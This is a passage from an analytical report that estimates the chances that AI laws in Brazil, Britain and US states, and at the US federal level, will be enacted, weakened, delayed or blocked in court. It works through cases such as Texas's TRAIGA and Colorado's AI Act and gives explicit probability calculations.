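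The bill was still before the Chamber in early November. One of the disputed provisions would make AI developers pay rights holders for the works they use (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

Brazil's bill will not lapse when the new Chamber takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules, which shelve many unfinished bills at the end of a four-year term, exempt those from the Senate or the president. A forecaster would be wrong to assume that it will lapse as Canada's bill did, or as unfinished bills do in the US Congress.

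When a bill has no reliable timetable, a rough rule is that an event pending for *T* months has about a *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*) chance of happening in the next *t* months. The rule assumes that today is a random moment in the wait and that the event will eventually happen. The Chamber has had Bill 2338 for about 21 months, so the chance that it votes within the next 12 is about 12 ÷ 33, or 36%. That is probably a little high, because the vote may never come. If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate has to consider the changes before the president can sign the bill.

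In Brazil, enforcement may depend on a second bill. In December 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress PL 6237/2025, which would create a national system for AI governance, including a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The Brazilian Report's *Lula presents Congress with AI bill* says the president's bill was meant to settle an institutional dispute and left the most sensitive restrictions to Bill 2338. Brazil's constitution lets only the president introduce bills that create federal agencies or set their structure. Because a senator introduced Bill 2338, companies could challenge the powers it gives to regulators if Congress passed it alone. A forecast of enforceable law in Brazil should therefore consider both bills.

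### Britain's unintroduced bill

The British government has promised a bill on frontier AI since the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session. In the speech, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. The 97% rate for British government bills does not apply yet, because it covers only bills already introduced in Parliament.

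After 29 months without a bill, the waiting rule gives a starting estimate of 12 ÷ 41, or about 29%, for the chance that the government will introduce one in the next 12 months. Multiplying by 0.97, the chance that an introduced bill eventually passes, gives a 28% chance that both will happen. The chance that a bill passes by the end of 2027 is lower. It would be 14% if half of the bills introduced in those 12 months passed by then, but that share is invented.

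News should change this estimate more than the passage of time. A published draft or a named bill in a King's Speech would justify a large increase, but another consultation would justify only a very small one. The bill's content is unknown, so the 14% covers any general AI bill, including one without the promised duties on frontier developers.

### What global tallies leave out

International counts of AI laws can't show what share of proposed bills pass. Stanford HAI's 2026 index, which covers the G20 group of large economies, includes only enacted laws. It counts 17 in South Korea from 2016 to 2025, ten each in France and Japan, nine in Italy, six in the United Kingdom, three in Brazil and one in Canada. Canada's total excludes the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which its government introduced but which never became law.

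The laws in the count also differ too much to be treated as successes when forecasting general AI bills. Six of them are British, but Britain has no general AI act. According to the index, a single major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and the index counts a large law with several AI provisions once. The count excludes Vietnam's act because Vietnam is not in the G20.

Stanford's 2025 index also tracked mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, which rose 21% across 75 countries in 2024. Mentions measure attention, and a stalled bill can produce hundreds of them through hearings and debates, while one that passes quickly may produce a handful. Dividing a country's laws by its mentions would therefore give lower figures to countries with long debates and would still not count failed bills.

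### A sample that includes the failures

A usable pass rate starts from bills introduced, selected by a rule set before anyone looks at their outcomes. A suitable rule here is to include any bill that a national government introduced from 2021 onward to govern AI across many sectors. The next step is to search parliaments' own registers by date of introduction, since news coverage and law trackers overrepresent bills that passed. Each bill then counts as law, failed or pending.

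This rule excludes South Korea's act, which grew out of members' bills, and Brazil's Bill 2338. Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 is out too, because members of parliament presented it. Britain has no bill to include, and bills that only carry out the EU AI Act don't count, since EU law obliges governments to pass them. Seven well-known cases remain:

| Government bill | Introduced | Result | Broad duties on companies, with penalties? |
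|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | June 2022 | Failed, January 2025 | Yes |
| Chile, AI bill | May 2024 | Pending, passed by the lower house in 2025 | Yes |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | May 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Only a few |
| Japan, AI promotion act | February 2025 | Law, May 2025 | No |
| Taiwan, AI Basic Act | August 2025 | Law, December 2025 | No |
| Vietnam, AI law | October 2025 | Law, December 2025 | Yes |
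| Brazil, PL 6237/2025 | December 2025 | Pending | Mainly sets up governance bodies |

Four of the five bills with an outcome (80%) became law, the same as Saiegh's rate for government bills in parliamentary systems. The match is partly luck, because with only five cases the standard 95% interval runs from 28% to over 99%. The sample is too small to show whether government AI bills usually pass or usually fail. Leaving out Vietnam, where the outcome was never in doubt, lowers the rate to 75% and makes the interval even wider.

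The rate also depends on how one counts pending bills. If Chile's and Brazil's bills both fail, it drops to 57% (4 of 7), and if both pass, it rises to 86% (6 of 7). Anyone who reuses the table should recheck the status of Chile's bill, because the government that introduced it left office in March 2026.

The true rate is probably somewhat below 80%. Enacted laws attract international attention, while a government bill that stalls in a smaller country may not, so any bills missing from this sample are more likely to be failures. All four successes came in 2025, when governments were watching and borrowing from one another, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated laws would be. A forecast for a new government bill should be based mainly on that country's long record of government bills, with this sample used mainly to check that AI bills don't pass at a very different rate.

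The last column of the table matters more for forecasting AI safety rules. Of the five resolved cases, only Vietnam's bill became law with broad duties on companies and penalties behind them, though Italy's makes two if its narrower duties count. The governments of Japan and Taiwan chose a lighter approach from the start, so their bills didn't lose such duties on the way to passage. When a government has promised a bill but not published it, a forecaster could reasonably put the chance of a broad, enforceable duty at 20% to 40%, even if some bill seems certain to be introduced. Once the text is public and contains the duty, the country's usual passage rate for government bills is the better starting point.

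## Weakening, delay and legal challenge

When an enacted state law places a duty on AI companies, that duty has about an 80% chance of taking effect and staying enforceable. This estimate is based on eight laws, five of which started in 2026. Whether a proposed duty is enacted depends mostly on its type. Disclosure duties usually remain in the bill in some form, while duties to assess or audit AI systems remain less than half the time.

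### Scoring what a bill loses

To measure how much a proposal was weakened, a forecaster can list each thing its first public version requires or forbids companies to do, then mark each item as kept, narrowed or removed in the signed text. An item is narrowed if the signed text applies it to fewer companies or situations, or requires proof of intent that the first version did not. It is removed if it no longer binds companies, even if it still binds the government.

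The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) lost most of its duties on companies before it passed. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed it as HB 1709 in December 2024. That version, published as the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, focused on "high-risk" systems, those that strongly influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* reports that companies objected to the requirements as vague and too broad, and that Capriglione dropped the bill. In March 2025 he filed HB 149 under the same title, with very few requirements for the private sector, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0*. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

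The table compares HB 1709 with the Texas Legislature's text of HB 149 as filed and the Texas Legislature's final version.

| Duty on companies in HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Narrowed to a ban on intentional discrimination | Same |
| Give business customers a report on each high-risk system | Removed | Removed |
| Assess each system's impact every year | Removed | Removed |
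| Adopt a risk-management policy | Removed | Removed |
| Withdraw or suspend systems that break the rules | Removed | Removed |
| Report discrimination to the state | Removed | Removed |
| Keep records of generative AI training data | Removed | Removed |
| Make advertisers on a platform accept AI terms | Removed | Removed |
| Tell consumers that they are dealing with AI | Removed | Narrowed to health care providers |
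| Explain decisions and let consumers appeal | Kept | Removed |
| No manipulation that causes significant harm | Narrowed to intentional acts | Narrowed to inciting self-harm, violence or crime |
| No social scoring | Removed (government only) | Removed (government only) |
| No identifying people from scraped images | Removed (government only) | Removed, though an older biometrics law still applies |
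| No inferring sensitive traits from biometrics | Removed | Removed |
| No exploiting personal traits to cause harm | Removed | Removed |
| No systems able to make illegal sexual images | Narrowed to systems built solely for that | Same |

Of the 16 duties, four survived in narrower form and 12 (75%) were removed. The duties could be divided differently, but that probably would not change the share removed by much. Treating the six bans at the bottom of the table as one duty, for example, leaves 11 duties, of which eight (73%) were removed.

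Eleven of the 12 losses happened when Capriglione refiled the bill as HB 149, before either chamber had voted on it. A forecaster who compared only the filed and signed versions of HB 149 would have missed most of the weakening, so the comparison needs to include versions filed under earlier bill numbers.

The remaining duties also became harder to enforce. HB 1709 would have set fines of $50,000 to $100,000 for most violations that a company failed to fix within 30 days. The final act gives companies 60 days and sets the penalty for a fixable violation at $10,000 to $12,000. HB 1709 would also have let the attorney general open an investigation on reasonable cause, but the act provides for investigative demands only after someone complains through the office's website.

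Some changes made the law stricter. HB 1709 exempted small businesses, but the final act does not. Legislators also added a ban on chatbots that simulate sexual conduct while imitating a child. A score that covers only the original duties misses additions like these, so they need a separate list.

### Turning the scores into a probability

The 8% starting rate for state bills that bind companies doesn't include the chance that a specific duty survives. The type of duty is the best available guide to that chance.

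Five prominent proposals that began with both disclosure and assessment duties became law between 2024 and 2026: Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Texas's TRAIGA, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All five kept some disclosure duty, although Texas narrowed its duty to health care. Only Colorado and Illinois enacted the duty to assess or audit systems. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, to allow for the small sample, gives an estimated survival rate of 6 in 7 (86%) for disclosure duties and 3 in 7 (43%) for assessment duties.

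These rates apply to proposals that become law. They may be too high for bills in general, because the Colorado and Illinois laws drew attention partly for how much they required. Colorado also repealed its assessment duty two years later, a failure at a later step in the chain.

### What automated text comparison can detect

Reading thousands of bills this closely would take too long, so researchers have tried software. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, analyzed 1,564 state and 240 federal AI bills introduced from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, for a total of 1,804.

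The researchers measured how closely each bill's wording matched two model bills that legislators had borrowed from, one from Workday, which sells software for managing employees, and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 was very similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model, and far fewer bills resembled Workday's in 2025 than in 2024. The researchers also mapped how the definitions within a bill refer to one another. Circular definitions can reveal a loophole, or just a need for minor clarification.

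This method is good at finding copies of a bill and related bills, so it could help a forecaster notice that a dead proposal has returned under a new number, as TRAIGA did. But the study can't show how much any bill weakened, because Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each one.

Even when both versions of a bill are available, a similarity score measures shared words, not legal effect. HB 1709 banned AI systems "capable of producing" certain illegal images. The final act bans developing or distributing a system only if the developer or distributor acts "with the sole intent" of producing them. That change of a few words exempts almost every general-purpose image generator. Renumbering a chapter would change more text without affecting anyone's duties.

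The researchers shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words by keeping only the passages near AI-related keywords, on average 23% of the text. This could remove a clause on penalties or start dates that doesn't mention AI, even though that clause may determine whether the duty is enforceable.

Software is therefore most useful for finding which passages changed between two versions. A person still has to read those passages and decide whether each duty is kept, narrowed or removed.

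### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programs and assess their systems' effects each year.

Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session. That August, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic", a remark xAI (2026) later quoted in a complaint against the state. Polis then called a special session, where legislators agreed only to delay the start to June 30, 2026.

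Trackers can misreport such a delay as a new requirement. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) describes the special-session law, SB 25B-004, as an "Algorithmic Transparency Act" that required disclosures and impact assessments. Elsewhere it says the law delayed the 2024 act, and Consumer Finance Monitor and xAI's complaint describe it the same way. A forecaster who relied on the first description would count the delay as a second successful AI law.

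In October 2025 Polis convened a working group that included consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. On March 17, 2026, the group published a replacement that all its members supported. Legislators introduced SB 26-189, which was based on that replacement, on May 1. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on May 14.

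The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk-management programs and the notices to the attorney general. From January 1, 2027, it requires companies to do the following when software materially influences an important decision about someone:

- Developers must give the businesses that use their software documentation on its intended uses, training data and limits.
- Businesses must tell people that they use the software.
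- After an unfavorable decision, they must explain the software's role within 30 days.
- People can have incorrect data corrected and can ask for a human to review the decision, to the extent that a review is commercially reasonable.
- Developers and businesses must keep records for three years.

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

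The start date could still have little practical effect. Colorado Attorney General Weiser has to adopt detailed rules by January 1. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office promised a revised draft by September 23, but it released the draft on October 6. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the draft keeps the January date. Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted more, including at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, because a statement of enforcement policy does not bind the office later.

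### The pause on enforcement in Colorado

A court order also stops Weiser from enforcing the new law, and it will probably still be in force when the law takes effect. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the 2024 act would force developers to change their models' output to suit the state's views. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Weiser and xAI then asked the court to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the order as the result of that joint request, so the judge did not rule that the act was unlawful.

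The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) covers the 2024 act and any law that replaced it that session. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. xAI has not had to make that request yet, because the deadline is 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

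Davis Wright Tremaine calculated an earlier deadline, June 11, by counting from the replacement law. But the order refers to the "final adoption of rulemaking", and LawFuel also counts from the rules. Enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

If Weiser's office adopts the rules on December 15, xAI's request is due by January 12, 2027. If the court then takes three months to decide and sides with the state, the office can pursue violations that happen after April 26. With 60 days for a company to fix the problem, the first ordinary lawsuit could come in late June, almost six months after the law takes effect. There is therefore perhaps a 10% chance that Colorado can enforce these duties on March 1, 2027, mostly because xAI could drop its suit or the parties could agree to end the pause.

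The lawsuit probably did not cause the repeal. The working group had agreed on a replacement for the act three weeks before xAI sued, and legislators had been trying to change it for more than a year. The suit may have helped the bill pass quickly, but the approaching end of the session on May 13 would have done so too.

### Spotting a law at risk of delay

Colorado's act had more than 20 months between signature and start, which gave opponents two regular legislative sessions and a special session to change it. A simple way to judge the risk of such changes is to count the regular sessions that begin between a law's signing and its start. SB 53 and TRAIGA had none and started on time, as did two 2026 laws, from Minnesota and Connecticut, that took effect within months. California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, had one and also started on time.

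That makes four out of four for laws with no new regular session in between, and one out of two for the others. Special sessions are harder to predict, though Colorado postponed its act in one. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, but there is good reason to expect one, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties after a similarly long wait. The audit duty in Illinois, which starts in 2028, should get a lower forecast than the rest of that act because legislators will meet in 2027. Forecasts should be lower still when the governor who signs a law, or the official who must enforce it, expresses doubts about it.

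### Threats, suits, injunctions and rulings

A headline about a "challenge" to an AI law can refer to events with very different effects.

| Event | Can the state still enforce the law? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Yes | Trump's 2025 order criticizing Colorado's act |
| Suit filed | Yes | xAI against California and Minnesota |
| Agreed pause | No, though no judge has found the law invalid | xAI against Colorado |
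| Preliminary injunction denied | Yes, while the case continues | California's training-data law |
| Preliminary injunction granted | No, while the case continues | California's AB 2839, in 2024 |
| Final ruling against the law | No, unless a higher court reverses it | AB 2839 and AB 2655, in 2025 |

The two laws that courts have struck down both concerned election deepfakes. In September 2024, California enacted AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-made election material, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Within weeks, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much that is false. He also ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section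 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A federal law can therefore preempt a state AI law even if it was passed before the technology existed.

Laws aimed at AI developers have done better so far. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that no later ruling could repair. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

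xAI failed to get one against AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found on March 5 that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI's appeal was pending in late April, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

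xAI also failed to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude or sexual images of real people. Legislators had passed the ban by a combined 197 votes to 1, and xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before it took effect. The court refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. Forecasters should therefore consider when a company files as well as what it argues.

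Courts have decided three contested requests for a preliminary injunction in these cases and granted one, against AB 2839, the election law. Adding one hypothetical grant and one hypothetical denial gives an estimated rate of 2 in 5, or 40%. The same calculation without AB 2839 gives 1 in 4, or 25%. The same company brought both cases in which the request was denied, and courts could still block either law at a later stage.

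The chance that a court blocks a new law also depends on whether anyone sues:

P(blocked) = P(sued) × P(blocked | sued)

If a typical law that binds companies has a 25% chance of being challenged in court, and a challenge has a 35% chance of success, courts will block about 9% of such laws. For a broad act that a large developer opposes, a 60% chance of a challenge would raise the figure to 21%. The 25% and 60% are judgments, because nobody has counted how many state AI laws end up in court.

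### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's executive order against state AI laws made the federal government another possible plaintiff. It called for a Justice Department task force to litigate against such laws, which the attorney general announced to staff on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws by March 11 and refer them to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

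The order does not itself block any state law. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first identify and refer a law, the Justice Department must then sue, and a judge must grant an injunction. If each step had a 30% chance of happening, given the one before, the order would lead to an injunction against a state law less than 3% of the time. The 30% is invented, but it illustrates why signing the order should have changed forecasts for most state laws very little.

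The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, and the Colorado suit was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex but let them discriminate to promote diversity. The department did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work.

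Colorado repealed the duty of care, the main target of that argument, three weeks later. The administration still kept using the act as an example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the repealed law.

By early December 2026, the order's main result in court was the Justice Department's involvement in one paused case that a private company had started. No known ruling blocks a state AI law at the department's request. The order could still affect enforcement through federal funding. In his signing statement for TRAIGA, six months before the order, Governor Abbott wrote that if federal law came to bar states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to protect Texas's federal funding. A governor in that position could stop enforcing a law even if it had not been repealed or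 blocked in court.

### How many duties have survived

The table lists prominent state laws that put binding duties on AI companies or online platforms, with their status in early December 2026.

| Law | Main duties | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Limits on election deepfakes | September 2024 | Struck down |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Platforms remove or label election deepfakes | January 2025 | Struck down |
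| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Care, assessments, risk management | Postponed to June 2026 | Repealed before it started |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | Training-data summaries | January 2026 | In force, injunction denied |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Bans on certain intentional harms | January 2026 | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks, incident reports | January 2026 | In force |
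| Minnesota nudification ban (2026) | No AI-made nude images of real people | August 2026 | In force, injunction denied |
| Connecticut CART Act (2026) | Includes disclosure of AI-related layoffs | October 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety frameworks, incident reports | January 2027 | Not started |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety frameworks, audits | 2027, audits in 2028 | Not started |
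| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Notices, explanations, human review | January 2027 | Not started, enforcement paused |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 (2026) | Chatbot safeguards for children and people at risk of suicide | January 2027 | Not started |

Eight of these laws have taken effect or failed, and five of the eight (63%) are in force. The standard 95% interval for that rate is 24% to 91%. Without the two election laws, which faced unusually strong free-speech objections, the rate is five out of six (83%).

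Estimating the last two factors in the chain separately gives a similar result. Seven of the eight laws took effect (88%), and courts have left five of those seven in place. The other two were election laws. For a new law that binds AI developers, a reasonable forecast is a 90% chance of taking effect and a 90% chance of not being blocked, or 81% for both.

The list probably overrepresents troubled laws, because lawsuits and repeals attract attention. MultiState counted 26 laws in 2025 that bind private developers or deployers, most of them narrow, and only two of those are in the table under their own numbers. The forecast for a narrow law on insurers or therapy chatbots could reasonably start at 90% for both factors together. The forecast for a broad law against algorithmic discrimination should start well below 80%, because the only one enacted by a state, Colorado's, never applied. The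 forecast for limits on political deepfakes should be lower than either.

The other weakness is that five of these laws have been in force for only two to eleven months, so "in force" mostly means that they have survived their first challenges.

### Whether states have used these duties

State attorneys general do nearly all the enforcing, so forecasting enforcement largely means predicting what one elected official in each state will do. Colorado's attorney general has sole authority to enforce the state's new law, and only California's can seek penalties under SB 53. In Texas, the attorney general can seek $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't fix. Agencies that license professionals can add penalties, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended them. Neither the Texas nor the Colorado law lets private citizens sue under it.

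California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI may be the first case under a frontier safety law. Minnesota's attorney general has so far defended the state's nudification ban in court against xAI.

A law like TRAIGA can be in force and seldom lead to a lawsuit. Under most of its bans, the state must prove what a company intended. A company is not liable for a customer's prohibited use of its system, or for a violation that it discovers through its own testing. The attorney general must also give notice and wait 60 days before suing, so the earliest possible lawsuit was in early March 2026. A company that fixes the problem within those 60 days avoids a lawsuit. Someone who counts lawsuits would miss any such fix, even though the law had changed what the company did.

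A lack of penalties also proves little because the record is short. The five laws in force have been enforceable for a combined total of about 39 months. Even zero penalties in that time would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as one penalty per law every 13 months. A forecaster asked about a first penalty in 2027 should give more weight to the attorney general's stated priorities, any open investigation and the length of the notice period than to the lack of penalties so far.

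## Combining the rates into a forecast of binding AI safety rules

A frontier safety bill filed in one US state for 2027 has about a 10% chance of becoming law. There is about a 45% chance that at least one more state enacts such a law by the end of 2027, and about a 12% chance that Congress enacts one by the end of 2028.

| Event | Forecast | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier bill in one state becomes law before its session ends | 10% | 5% to 20% |
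| A state other than California, New York or Illinois enacts a frontier law by December 31, 2027 | 45% | 30% to 60% |
| A federal statute puts safety duties on frontier developers by December 31, 2028 | 12% | 5% to 20% |

A law counts here only if it requires developers of the most capable models to take safety measures, such as publishing a safety framework, and sets a consequence for breach. Connecticut's whistleblower provision would not count.

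### One new state bill

Three of the 16 frontier proposals that states considered from 2024 to 2026 became law, and a sample that small could owe its 19% rate to luck. The 8% rate for all state bills that bind AI companies comes from hundreds of bills, but few of them resemble a frontier bill. A *beta-binomial* calculation combines the two by treating the broad rate as a batch of imaginary bills and adding the real close cases:

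P(law) = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + n)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of imaginary laws and imaginary failures, *n* is the number of close cases, and *s* is the number of those that became law. Two imaginary laws and 23 imaginary failures give a starting rate of 8%. Adding 16 close cases, three of which became law, raises the rate to 5 ÷ 41, or 12%. The small-sample correction that adds one success and one failure is the same calculation with a starting rate of 50%.

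The choice of 25 imaginary bills is a judgment about how closely frontier bills resemble other bills that bind companies. With 10 imaginary bills at the same 8% rate, the answer would be 15%, and with 100 it would be 9%. The choice of close cases matters about as much:

| Close cases | Laws | Proposals | Rate alone | Rate after updating from 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2024–2026 | 3 | 16 | 19% | 12% |
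| Pending in 2026 | 1 | 13 | 8% | 8% |
| States under full Democratic control | 3 | 11 | 27% | 14% |
| Other states | 0 | 5 | 0% | 7% |

If the assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate for the first row is between 5% and 21%. The 10% forecast is between the first two rows and allows for the weaker results of 2026 and a small double count, since SB 53 is in both the broad rate and the close cases.

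The last two rows are for forecasters who know which state the bill is in. In a state under full Democratic control, 14% is a reasonable starting estimate. In other states, 5% is a better starting estimate than 7% as long as the White House opposes such laws.

All three frontier laws kept their duties to publish a framework and report incidents, so the 10% applies to those duties without adjustment. An audit duty has about a 43% chance of surviving, so its chance of enactment is about 4%.

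After enactment, a duty on AI companies has about an 81% chance of taking effect and withstanding court challenges. That figure excludes the risk, about 12%, that the next Congress overrides state frontier laws. The chance that the duty to publish a framework becomes and stays enforceable is therefore 0.10 × 0.81 × 0.88, or about 7%. For an audit duty, it is about 3%.

### Turning a session's rate into a rate by a date

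A bill that carries over can become law in 2028, so its chance by the end of 2027 is lower than 10%. At least 13 of the 48 AI bills that California considered in 2025 became law within two years, nine of them in the first year. If a frontier bill followed that pattern, its chance by the end of 2027 would be about 7% (0.10 × 9 ÷ 13). In a state without carry-over, the chance by the end of 2027 is the full 10%.

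Where no such record exists, a forecaster can assume that the chance is spread evenly over time:

P(by time t) = 1 − (1 − P)^(t ÷ T)

*P* is the chance over the full period *T*. If an event has a 12% chance of happening over two years, its chance in the first year is 1 − 0.88^0.5, or about 6%. The formula also converts the chance over a short period into the chance over a longer one. If a state has a 10% chance of passing a law in each session, its chance over two sessions is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

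Governors signed all three frontier laws after July 1, on July 6, September 29 and December 19. A forecast for July 1, 2027 should therefore be less than half the forecast for the whole year. The timing of AI laws in general suggests a smaller reduction of about a quarter, since states had enacted 76% of 2025's AI laws by July 1 of that year.

### At least one more state

Eight states have considered a frontier bill without passing a full frontier law: Connecticut, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. If legislators file again in all eight, and each state has an independent chance *p* of passing a law, the chance that at least one does so is:

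P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 10% and *n* at 8, the answer is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. When states have different chances, the forecaster multiplies their chances of failing and subtracts the product from 1. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Virginia were under full Democratic control when they considered their bills. At 14% for those three and 5% for the other five, the result is 1 − (0.86³ × 0.95⁵), or 51%. The November 2026 elections may have changed who controls some of these states, so the forecaster needs to check the inputs in January.

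New Jersey may belong on the list. Brennen named it in July among the states with significant proposals on frontier models or chatbots, and its session continues into 2027. Giving it a 10% chance raises the total to 56%.

These totals are too high because the states' outcomes are not independent. A federal preemption law would end most of the chances at once, and a serious threat of one could persuade legislators in several states to wait. Many of the bills also share text or ideas. In 2026, bills that combined transparency with a child-protection plan failed in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. They may have failed for the same reason, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated failures.

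An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 2027 is equally likely to be a good or a bad year for frontier bills, and each of eight states has an 18% chance of enacting one in a good year and a 2% chance in a bad year. Each state's overall chance is still 10%. The chance of at least one law is 80% in a good year and 15% in a bad one, for an average of 47%, compared with 57% from the formula for independent states.

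Shared causes instead raise the chance that many states pass laws. In the same example, the chance that three or more states pass a law is 8%, compared with 4% if the states were independent. A forecast that assumes independence may therefore underestimate the chance of many state laws.

Taking ten points off 56% leaves about 45%. The recent record supports a figure near that. No state enacted a full frontier law in 2024, two did in 2025 and one did in 2026, so at least one new state enacted one in two of the three years. But California, New York and Illinois were probably among the likeliest to act, and they can't count as new states again.

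A law enacted in 2027 would rarely impose enforceable duties that year. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, and New York's and Illinois's laws had longer waits. All three start dates fall at the beginning of a year. A law signed in the summer or fall of 2027 would most likely start in 2028, so the chance that another state can enforce such duties by December 31, 2027 is perhaps 5%.

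### A federal statute by the end of 2028

A deadline of December 31, 2028 gives a proposal almost all of the next Congress, which runs from January 3, 2027 to January 3, 2029. President Trump will be in office throughout.

A federal proposal that would bind AI companies has a 2% to 3% chance of becoming law by any route. Several such proposals exist. Baeza Garcia (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Senate negotiators have their own draft. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

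Putting these proposals into the "at least one" formula would be a mistake. They compete for the same votes and floor time, and Congress would probably merge them or pass only one. The main question is whether leaders reach a deal, and a deal could take two forms:

P(federal duties) = P(preemption) × P(duties | preemption) + P(no preemption) × P(duties | no preemption)

The chance that the next Congress overrides state AI laws is about 12%. Democrats will control both chambers and are unlikely to accept that without federal duties in return, so the chance that such a law contains safety duties could be 75%. If Congress does not override state laws, the ordinary 3% chance of binding safety rules applies. The total chance of binding rules is therefore 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.03, or about 12%. The 75% is a judgment, and the 12% for preemption also relies heavily on judgment.

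History gives some reason not to set the chance of preemption much lower. Carnegie Endowment notes that Congress has had to decide whether to override state law for many new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. One of its usual reasons for doing so was to stop conflicting state rules from fragmenting a national industry, and AI companies make the same complaint about state rules today.

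The argument for a lower figure is that a deal may not get enough votes. Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concluded that there would most likely be no deal before the midterms, because of polarization and the 60 votes needed in the Senate. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are also split between those who want to compromise and those who want sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat undercut the June draft. The Institute for Law & AI described that draft's two sponsors as relatively junior members who did not appear to have their leaders' backing.

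*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

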